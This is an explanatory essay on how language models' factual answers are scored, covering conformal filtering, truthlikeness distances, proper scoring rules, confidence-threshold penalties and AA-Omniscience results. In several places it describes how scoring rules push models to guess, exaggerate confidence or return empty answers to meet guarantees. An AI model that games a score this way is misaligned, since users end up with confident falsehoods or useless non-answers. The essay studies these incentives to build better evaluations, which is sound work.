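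The contradiction in the last row of the table has the highest possible content because it rules out everything. Adding detail to a false statement also raises its content, whether or not the detail is true. The same problem affects a measure that Popper considered after his first definition failed, which compared theories by their true consequences alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the false claim that there are nine planets gets closer to the truth by that measure when someone adds that they are all made of green cheese. A scorer can therefore use content to weight claims that have already passed a check, but not as a substitute for checking them.

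### How many bits a model stores

Researchers also use bits to measure how much a model has learned. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts written as triples. Researchers who generate the facts themselves know the prior probability of each one. For example, if they invent a million people and draw each birth year at random from 128 years, each birth year contains 7 bits and the whole set contains 7 million.

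Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (a number adjusted during training), even when each parameter is compressed to eight bits. At that rate, storing the invented birth years would take at least 3.5 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

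According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues later refined the figure to about 3.6 bits per parameter by separating memorised text from general patterns. The same paper cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. That is over 100 times the size of the model that could supposedly hold Wikipedia and the textbooks. Both estimates may be right, since the sources contain different facts, but it would be unwise to use either to measure how much of the world's knowledge fits into a model.

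The number of bits a model stores also doesn't measure its accuracy, because a false birth year takes up as many bits as a true one.

### Removing content to make answers safer

A detailed claim can't be more probable than a less detailed claim that it implies. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use this to make answers more reliable. Abraham Lincoln, for example, was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A system that has low confidence in the farm can fall back on "Hodgenville", then "Kentucky", then "the United States", and finally no answer. Each step gives up some content and is at least as likely to be true as the one before.

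In their experiments, the software deletes uncertain claims instead of rewording them:

1. GPT-4 answers a question, and the software splits the answer into claims.
2. GPT-4 answers the same question five more times. A claim's confidence score is the number of these answers in which it also appears.
3. For a set of calibration questions, people check every claim. The software then finds the lowest cut-off for each question at which all the remaining claims are correct, and at which they stay correct if the cut-off rises further.
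4. The software sorts these cut-offs and chooses one that is high enough for the target. With 49 calibration questions and a target of 80%, it chooses the 40th lowest.
5. When a new question comes in, the software deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and joins the rest into an answer.

This works because a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, so its own cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the order. The chosen cut-off therefore has a 40/50 = 80% chance of being high enough. With *n* calibration questions and a permitted error rate of α, the software takes the cut-off in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

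The guarantee covers the whole answer. With a target of 80%, at least 80% of answers should contain no false claim, which is much stricter than a precision of 80%. But the guarantee holds only on average across questions, so answers about film stars could be right nearly every time while answers about minor historians are right only half the time.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested 50 questions from each of three sets and checked the claims themselves, counting subjective statements as correct. Before filtering, about 25% of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

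The deleted claims are often the specific ones. The filtered biography of Michael Valpy no longer gives his date and place of birth but still describes him as a Canadian journalist who has written several books. If this is typical, half the claims contain less than half the information.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it always satisfies the guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. The last column below follows from the others and gives the share of answers that satisfy the guarantee:

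| Target | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported | Empty or fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 85.2% | 90.9% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 88.5% | 97.6% |

The system meets every target, but it meets the 95% target mainly by returning nothing to four in five users. Of the answers that contain claims, 88.5% are fully supported, well short of 95%.

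A newer model doesn't remove the problem. At the same target, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna gave non-empty answers to between 17.2% and 51.2% of questions, depending on the question set. The range for Llama 3.1 8B on the same sets was 21.0% to 60.2%. The filter depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones, so these results don't mean that Llama knows more.

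*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) criticises the usual measures of factuality for rewarding empty and vague answers. It recommends also reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many contain enough information to answer the question. It also found that filtering becomes unreliable when the new questions differ from the calibration questions or when the system is given irrelevant passages. Deleting individual claims can also damage an argument, because the next step may depend on the deleted claim. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

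### Similarity to the truth

Truth and content don't distinguish a slightly wrong claim from a very wrong one. The solar system has eight planets, so "there are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" are both false, and they contain about the same amount of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where a false claim seems better than a true one. "The number of planets is not nine" is true, but "there are nine planets" gives a much better idea of the number.

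To measure how much a person knows, Treanor first considers the possibilities that their knowledge leaves open and asks how far the most remote of them is from the actual world. Learning that there are electrons greatly reduces this distance, while learning that a shirt has an even number of threads barely changes it. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this measure nobody could increase their knowledge by learning mathematics.

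His proposal to use similarity instead avoids this problem, because a picture of the world can be incomplete and still be a good likeness. A portrait of Genghis Khan can resemble him without showing whether he ever tasted spearmint. Resemblance depends on which properties two things share, so counting the shared properties won't measure it. Mount Everest shares infinitely many properties with an apple, but a copy of Mount Everest is not close to being a copy of an apple.

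An evaluator can't calculate how similar a model's answers are to the world as a whole. But philosophers who work on truthlikeness have proposed formulas for small sets of features, and Treanor thinks their similarity-based theories are broadly right.

### Distances in a three-feature world

Suppose again that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Tichý's count of errors puts "hot, rainy and not windy" at distance 1 from the truth, at least in this vocabulary. An incomplete claim such as "it is hot" is harder to score because it is compatible with four kinds of weather, at distances 0, 1, 1 and 2.

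Tichý and Graham Oddie take the average of these distances. Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure rewards claims that rule out more. In the simple form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, it adds the smallest distance to the sum of all the distances and divides by two. A lower number is better on both measures:

| Claim | True? | Distances | Average | Niiniluoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
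| hot and rainy | yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hot | yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| hot, rainy, not windy | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no claim | – | all eight | 1.5 | 6 |
| not hot | no | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| not hot, not rainy | no | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| not hot, not rainy, not windy | no | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both measures give sensible results for the first two rows, but they disagree about how to score mistakes. On Niiniluoto's measure in this form, a model that has wrongly claimed that it is not hot improves its score by adding the false claim that it is neither rainy nor windy. Saying nothing gets the worst score in the table. Different weights for the two parts of the formula would change this, but someone would have to choose them.

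Silence scores better than most errors under the average, which is probably what a user would want. But the average can also place a more informative true claim further from the truth than a less informative one. For example, "hot or not rainy" implies "hot or not rainy or windy", and both are true, but the first has an average distance of 1.5 and the second about 1.43.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it may be reasonable for one true claim to rule out more than another and still score as farther from the truth. For example, "the number of planets is 8, or somewhere from 10 to 20" and "the number of planets is 8, 19 or 20" are both true. The second rules out more, but it removes possibilities fairly close to the truth and keeps remote ones, so its average distance from the truth is 7.7, compared with 6.4 for the first. No one has yet found principles that everyone accepts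 and that single out one formula for closeness to the truth.

Gustavo Cevolani, Vincenzo Crupi and Roberto Festa proposed a simpler measure in 2011 for answers that consist of separate claims about basic features. If there are *n* features, and an answer gets *t* of them right and *f* wrong, its score is

*V* = (*t* − φ*f*) / *n*

where φ determines how much an error costs compared with what a correct claim earns. For the invented answers about Marie Curie, let *n* be the 50 facts on the evaluator's list, and suppose that Model B's four errors concern facts on the list that it didn't get right. Model A scores 5/50 = 0.10. Model B scores (36 − 4φ)/50, which is 0.64 if φ is 1 and 0.08 if φ is 8. B ranks higher unless an error costs more than 7.75 times what a correct claim earns.

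According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extending the formula to give partial credit to claims such as "it is hot or rainy" makes it nearly identical to one of the distance-based measures.

### A date wrong by a year or a century

Counting basic features gives the same penalty for a birth year of 1868 and one of 1967, although the first is wrong by a year and the second by a century. Measuring the distance in years separates them. If an evaluator uses the average distance from Curie's real birth year, 1867, some possible answers score as follows:

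| Answer | True? | Average distance in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1868 | no | 1 |
| 1870 | no | 3 |
| in the 1860s | yes | 3.1 |
| in the nineteenth century (1801–1900) | yes | 27.7 |
| 1967 | no | 100 |

The false answer "1870" ranks just above the true answer "in the 1860s". That ranking is fine for someone who only wants to know which scientists were Curie's contemporaries, but the vaguer answer is better for someone ordering a plaque, because they will know they still need to look up the year.

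To combine dates with other claims, the evaluator has to convert errors in years into marks. If the evaluator deducts a tenth of a mark for each year of error, 1868 scores 0.9 and 1967 scores 0. If the deduction is a two-hundredth, they score 0.995 and 0.5. No single scale suits every subject, because a one-year error is trivial for a Bronze Age battle but serious for the expiry date of a medicine.

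Many errors have no obvious scale. Curie, for example, was born in Warsaw in 1867. Kraków is closer to Warsaw than Vilnius is, but at the time Warsaw and Vilnius were both in the Russian Empire and Kraków was in Austria-Hungary. Which wrong answer is closer depends on whether the evaluator cares about geography or politics. Partial credit therefore works best for quantities and for questions where the evaluator can choose the scale before seeing any answers.

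### Weights that depend on the truth

Weights cause a further difficulty when a model answers with a probability instead of yes or no. One common penalty is the squared error, (*x* − *v*)², where *x* is the probability the model reports and *v* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This is a proper scoring rule, because a model gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the probability it actually assigns to the claim. Multiplying the penalty by a fixed weight doesn't change that.

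A weight that depends on whether the claim turns out to be true does change it. Suppose the weight is *a* if the claim is true and *b* if it is false. For a model with credence *p*, the expected penalty is

*pa*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*bx*²

The minimum is where the slope is zero:

−2*pa*(1 − *x*) + 2(1 − *p*)*bx* = 0

Solving for *x* gives the best report:

*x* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This equals *p* if the two weights are equal. But if *p* is 0.5, *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the best report is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Its expected penalty is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for the honest report of 0.5, so training a model on this score would teach it to exaggerate.

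Levinstein notes that proper rules exist for at least some cases of this kind. They penalise errors about true and false claims differently, but the extra weight depends on the probability the model reports, not on the outcome. His own theorem concerns weights that depend on other facts. For example, facts about Lyndon Johnson's childhood are worth knowing because he became president. If he had lost his second Senate campaign, his political career would have ended and few people would need to know about his childhood.

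Levinstein proves that no proper scoring rule can take this into account if it also meets three ordinary conditions. The total must be the sum of separate scores for each claim, each score must change smoothly with the reported probability, and moving that probability closer to the truth must always improve the score.

In an invented example of this distortion, a model gives a 50% probability that heavy rain fell upstream of a town. A flood follows heavy rain 60% of the time and happens 10% of the time without it. The evaluator gives the question about rain a weight of 6 if the town floods and 1 if it doesn't. The expected weight is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 if heavy rain fell and 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 if it didn't. Putting these into the formula for *x* gives a best report of 73%, although the model's credence is 50%. If floods were equally likely with and without rain, the two expected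 weights would be the same and the best report would be 50%. But a rule that is proper in general has to work for every set of credences, including those in which rain makes floods more likely.

Levinstein thinks this is a serious problem for the theory that accuracy is all that matters about a person's credences, because a fixed weight misjudges a claim's importance in some possible worlds. An evaluator has a more modest aim and can accept these misjudgments. The practical rule is to fix the weights before the truth is known, and not to change them when an error later turns out to have mattered.

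The person who writes the answer key for questions about the past already knows the truth, and may give "Did the bridge collapse?" a high weight only because it did. A model could then improve its score by exaggerating the probability of disasters. The evaluator can prevent this by asking someone who hasn't seen the answers to set the weights.

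## Points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

An evaluator with a fixed set of questions still needs a rule for turning answers into points. Percent correct gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, so always guessing gives a model a higher expected score than abstaining when unsure.

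Precision can reward a model for abstaining even when it would probably be right. It divides right answers by attempted answers, so a model that answers only the question it is most confident about, and gets it right, scores 100%. Another answer raises expected precision only if its chance of being right exceeds the current precision. A model at 95% would therefore lower its expected precision by adding an answer that is 90% likely to be right.

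SimpleQA combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean. As with F1@K, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model with an F-score of 50% gains from any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right, and the threshold is lower for weaker models.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else leads models to keep guessing. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer gets no points. They prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

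The paper then looks at ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer that contains some invented content.

There are always facts for a model to guess about, because some, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and can only be learned from text that states them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then by the paper's estimate a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (This applies the Good-Turing count of items seen once to training text.) Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but a developer aiming for a high percent correct has no reason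 to do that. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess can still earn points whenever the search fails.

The proof and the survey show that the incentive exists and is widespread, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Finding that out would take an experiment that changed the scoring used in training and measured the effect on the model.

### A penalty with an announced threshold

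The remedy in the OpenAI paper is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and score as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points

Suppose the model's answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives

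*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0

The two *pt* terms cancel, which leaves *p* − *t* > 0. So answering pays exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 |

The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. To avoid negative marks, an evaluator can give 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. This only rescales the points, so the best strategy stays the same.

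A small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini got slightly more questions right than gpt-5-thinking-mini but nearly three times as many wrong, so o4-mini ranks higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points.

Exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers, and they tell candidates the rule. Kalai and his co-authors want evaluations of models to state the rule too. If the threshold is secret, whether a cautious model outranks a bold one depends on which happens to suit the examiner's choice better. With a stated threshold, one model can be best at every value of *t* by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds *t* and abstaining otherwise. They call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by running the same questions at several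 thresholds and seeing whether the model's errors fall as they should when the threshold rises.

They also want the rule added to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, rather than to another hallucination test. A separate test would do little to discourage guessing if every other score developers publish still rewarded it.

### Objections to confidence targets

Whoever designs the test still has to choose the threshold *t*. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but the OpenAI paper argues that this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. It allows thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions state them. Stating the threshold makes the test fair to the models, but buyers still have to work out which threshold suits their own use.

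High thresholds also magnify the effect of faults in the test. If 3% of a test's items were faulty, as SimpleQA's may be, and a perfect model was marked wrong on all of them, it would score 97% under plain percent correct but only 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 70% with *t* at 0.9, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. Random error grows as well. For a hypothetical model that gets 60% of 1,000 questions right and 5% wrong, the standard error of the score is 1.9 points with a penalty of 1 and 6.8 points with a penalty of 9.

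People rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model could learn to abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. Even explicit instructions don't always work. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday with the words "If you know", and the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The rule works poorly for long answers. The paper suggests counting an answer that contains any falsehood as an error, though it acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose a biography contains 30 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model should refuse to write a biography that is almost entirely correct. An evaluator could apply the rule to each claim separately, but would then have to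 split the answer into claims.

Kalai and his co-authors also concede that three categories, right, wrong and "I don't know", are too few. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, but it doesn't fit naturally into any of the three. They defend the scheme as a practical improvement on having only two categories, which seems right for short questions with one exact answer.

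### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, rewrote or discarded ambiguous ones, and filtered them for difficulty. The ambiguous question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", for example, became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The process is cheap to repeat, but the developers acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour related models.

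Models answer without search or other tools. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. For another question, where the correct answer is Carl Ginet, a response of "I don't know" that also lists Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities counts as not attempted.

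The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is the confidence-target rule with *t* = 0.5, since an incorrect answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds. Unlike in Kalai's proposal, the prompt doesn't include the penalty. It includes an instruction for the model to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

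At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could cut the penalty to half a point, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third. But a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one is better off with no answers than with a model that is wrong more often than right. All 36 models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

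### What the hallucination rate measures

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate, which is incorrect answers as a share of all questions that the model did not answer correctly. If *r* is the share of correct answers and *h* the hallucination rate, incorrect answers make up *h*(1 − *r*) of all questions, and the main score is

100 × (*r* − *h*(1 − *r*))

Gemini 3 Pro's published score of 13 can be checked against its other results. The model, released in November 2025, got 54% of the questions right, according to VentureBeat, and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). It therefore got 0.88 × 46% = 40.5% of the questions wrong, and 54 − 40.5 = 13.5, which matches the published score after allowing for rounding. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives 53% right, which would make the score closer to 12,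 though rounding could explain that difference too.

Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88% is a share of the questions it did not get right, not of all its answers. It gave a wrong answer to 88% of those questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest.

Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but had a hallucination rate of 48%, according to the launch post, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It was therefore wrong on about 31% of the questions. The table rescores both models with other penalties, using these rounded figures:

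| Penalty | Threshold *t* | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.1 Opus | A silent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −67 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −310 | −240 | 0 |

With a penalty of 9 the ranking reverses, and both models score far below what they would get by abstaining on every question. They tie at a penalty of about 1.8, or a threshold of about 65%. The rescoring fairly describes the answers they gave, for someone to whom an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. But it is a poor forecast of how they would do in a test with that rule, because neither model was told about the penalty, and both might have abstained more if they had been.

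Abstention can change quickly from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Both models got about 55% of the questions right on a later Artificial Analysis chart. At that accuracy, a fall in the hallucination rate from 88% to 50% raises the main score by about 17 points, although the model answers hardly any more questions correctly.

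Like precision, the hallucination rate on its own rewards abstaining. Before the test's October 2026 revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings. Its rate was 1% because it abstained or answered partially on 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

### The standings in November 2026

The revised version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before and scores from the two versions aren't comparable. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis has since announced results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, so the order may have changed later that month.

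Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. Reports of 4.2% probably use the figure for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest rate in the table at 4%. Argon isn't among the top three on the main score, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right.

Carbon's score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it gets 22% wrong. Fable would rank above Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35%.

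Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, includes accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, but not the main score. Version 5.0.1 of the Index gives them weights of 10% and 5%, respectively. In version 4, each had a weight of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat.

Weighting accuracy and hallucination rate separately can rank models differently from the main score. Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right with a hallucination rate of 58%, for a main score of 10 against Gemini 3 Pro's 13. With the current weights, Claude's results would add 6.4 points to its Index (4.3 for accuracy and 2.1 for avoiding hallucination), and Gemini's would add 6.0 (5.4 and 0.6).

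The Index can also penalise a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 80% right and 15% wrong and abstains on 5%. Its hallucination rate is 15/20 = 75%, and it earns 8 + 1.25 = 9.25 points of the Index. A new version differs only in answering the remaining 5% correctly. With no abstentions left, every response that isn't correct is wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100% and it earns 8.5 points, although its main score rises from 65 to 70. The figures for a real model, Claude Fable 5.1, put it close to the point where replacing an abstention with a correct answer would leave its Index unchanged.

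### Scoring stated probabilities

Thresholds record only whether the model's confidence was above or below *t*. An evaluator who wants more can ask for the probability itself and apply a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reports. Let *x* be the probability that the model gives to a claim. The two usual penalties, where lower is better, are:

- the Brier rule, or squared error: (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false
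- the logarithmic rule: −ln *x* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *x*) if it is false

To see that the Brier rule is proper, suppose the model's credence is *p* and it reports *x*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p* − 2*px* + *x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The squared term is zero if *x* = *p* and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gets the best expected score. A report that is off by *d* scores *d*² worse on average.

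Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the distance from the truth, 1 − *x* for a true claim and *x* for a false one, a model with a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.3 if it reports 1. Training on that score would teach a model to report certainty in every claim for which its credence is above 0.5.

The logarithmic rule is proper too. Its expected penalty is −*p* ln *x* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*), and the slope is zero only where *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which means *x* = *p*. The difference from the Brier rule lies in how it treats confident errors:

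| Probability given to a false claim | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Under the logarithmic rule, one false claim that the model gave a probability of 100% outweighs any number of good answers. This suits someone who will risk a lot when the model is certain, but it is a problem if the answer key contains mistakes.

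The Brier rule amounts to testing the model at every confidence target at once. Suppose a model affirms a claim whenever *x* exceeds the target *t*, and multiply the points by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. If the claim is false, the model loses *t* at every target below *x*, which adds up to *x*²/2. If the claim is true, the model misses out on 1 − *t* at every target above *x*, which adds up to (1 − *x*)²/2. The Brier penalty is exactly twice the total in each case.

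These rules assume that the evaluator picks the claims. A model that writes its own answer and then states its confidence can get a perfect Brier score by answering nonsense with 0% confidence. Giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty removes this incentive. If the model honestly reports a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

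### Calibration and informativeness

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. The OpenAI paper takes this definition from the statistician Philip Dawid, who wrote about a weather forecaster in 1982. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, without being of any help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The Brier rule also rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. Take all the claims to which a model gives the same probability *x*, and let *o* be the share of them that are true. By the same algebra as in the proof, their average penalty is

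(*x* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The squared term measures miscalibration. The other term is small when nearly all the claims in the group are true or nearly all are false, so it measures how well the model has separated true claims from false ones.

Suppose three models give probabilities for the same 100 claims, of which 60 are true. Model E gives 60% to every claim. Model F gives 90% to 50 claims, of which 40 are true, and 30% to the other 50, of which 20 are true. Model G gives the same probabilities as F, except that it gives 99% wherever F gives 90%.

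| Model | Miscalibration | Sorting term | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.67 |
| F | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.62 |
| G | 0.023 | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.81 |

F beats E on both rules, although only E is perfectly calibrated. G beats E on the Brier rule but loses to it on the logarithmic rule, because G receives a penalty of 4.61 for each of its ten false claims at 99% confidence. Both rules are proper, so being proper doesn't determine whether E or G is better. The evaluator has to decide how bad a confident error is, much as when choosing *t*.

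Developers use a version of the logarithmic rule in the first stage of training, when a model's penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to the text that came next. The OpenAI paper argues that this pushes models towards calibration, and it reprints a chart showing GPT-4 to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at that stage. Later reinforcement learning, which optimises other goals, can make calibration worse.

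### Spoken, computed and inferred probabilities

Each of these rules needs a number, and evaluators can get one in three ways that may disagree for the same model and claim.

The model can state its confidence in its answer, as in "I'm 80% sure". This works with any chatbot, and if the developer trains the model on the score, a proper scoring rule rewards it for stating its confidence honestly. But the number is also generated text, so a model might always write 80% or 90% whatever its confidence, and the score would then measure that habit. Stated probabilities also sound odd in conversation, as in Kalai and his co-authors' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

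An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities for each next word can instead compute its confidence in an answer. This is straightforward for multiple-choice questions, because the possible answers are A, B, C and D. In free text, each probability applies to one string of words, but a claim can be worded in many ways. If a model gives 50% to "Warsaw", 30% to "In Warsaw" and 10% to "Warsaw, Poland", its probability for the city is at least 90%, and an evaluator who looks only at the first string will make the model seem much less sure than it is. Models from companies that don't release these probabilities can't be included in the comparison.

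The remaining way to get a probability is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree, as Mohri and Hashimoto did to decide which claims to delete. Someone has to judge which answers mean the same thing, and the share is only an estimate of the answer's long-run frequency. If that frequency is *q*, using the share from *n* attempts instead raises the expected Brier penalty by *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, which is 0.021 when *q* is 0.7 and *n* is 10. Under the logarithmic rule, ten identical wrong answers would get an infinite penalty. An evaluator can avoid that by adding one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement, which turns 10 out of 10 into 11 out of 12.

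Repeated answers can also agree closely and all be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which showed that it was guessing. But when the researchers asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1, so an evaluator who estimated probabilities from repeated answers would have given the right answer a probability of zero.

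## Scoring probabilities over infinitely many propositions

The Brier and logarithmic rules score one claim at a time, and the evaluator adds up the penalties for the claims on a list. Because a model can assign a probability to any claim it is given, the evaluator might try to avoid choosing a list by adding up the penalties over the whole claim space.

The total penalty can be infinite for every model. Suppose one model gives 90% to every true claim and 10% to every false one, while another gives 60% and 40%. Their Brier penalties (squared errors) are 0.01 and 0.16 per claim. After a million claims the totals are 10,000 and 160,000, but over infinitely many claims both are infinite, so the totals can't be used to rank the models. Here the first model is still better, because it does better on every claim. But real models each do better on some claims, and an average over an infinite list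 can depend on the order of the list, just as the share of true claims did.

### What coherence guarantees on a finite list

Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. One set of credences dominates another if it gets a lower penalty however the facts turn out. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences in a finite list of claims are coherent exactly when no other set dominates them under the Brier rule, as Kelley recounts in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2022). Later work extended this result to many other proper scoring rules.

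For example, a model that assigns 70% to rain and 50% to no rain is incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Its squared-error penalty is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it doesn't. Assigning 60% and 40% instead would lower the penalty to 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't.

### A lottery that breaks the guarantee

Kelley shows that coherence no longer rules out domination when the list is infinite. Suppose someone draws a whole number, and a model gives a credence of 0 to each of the propositions "the number is at most 0", "the number is at most 1" and so on. Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, interpret these as credences about a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, where every finite group of tickets has probability zero. They are coherent if the laws of probability only require finitely many probabilities to add up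 at a time.

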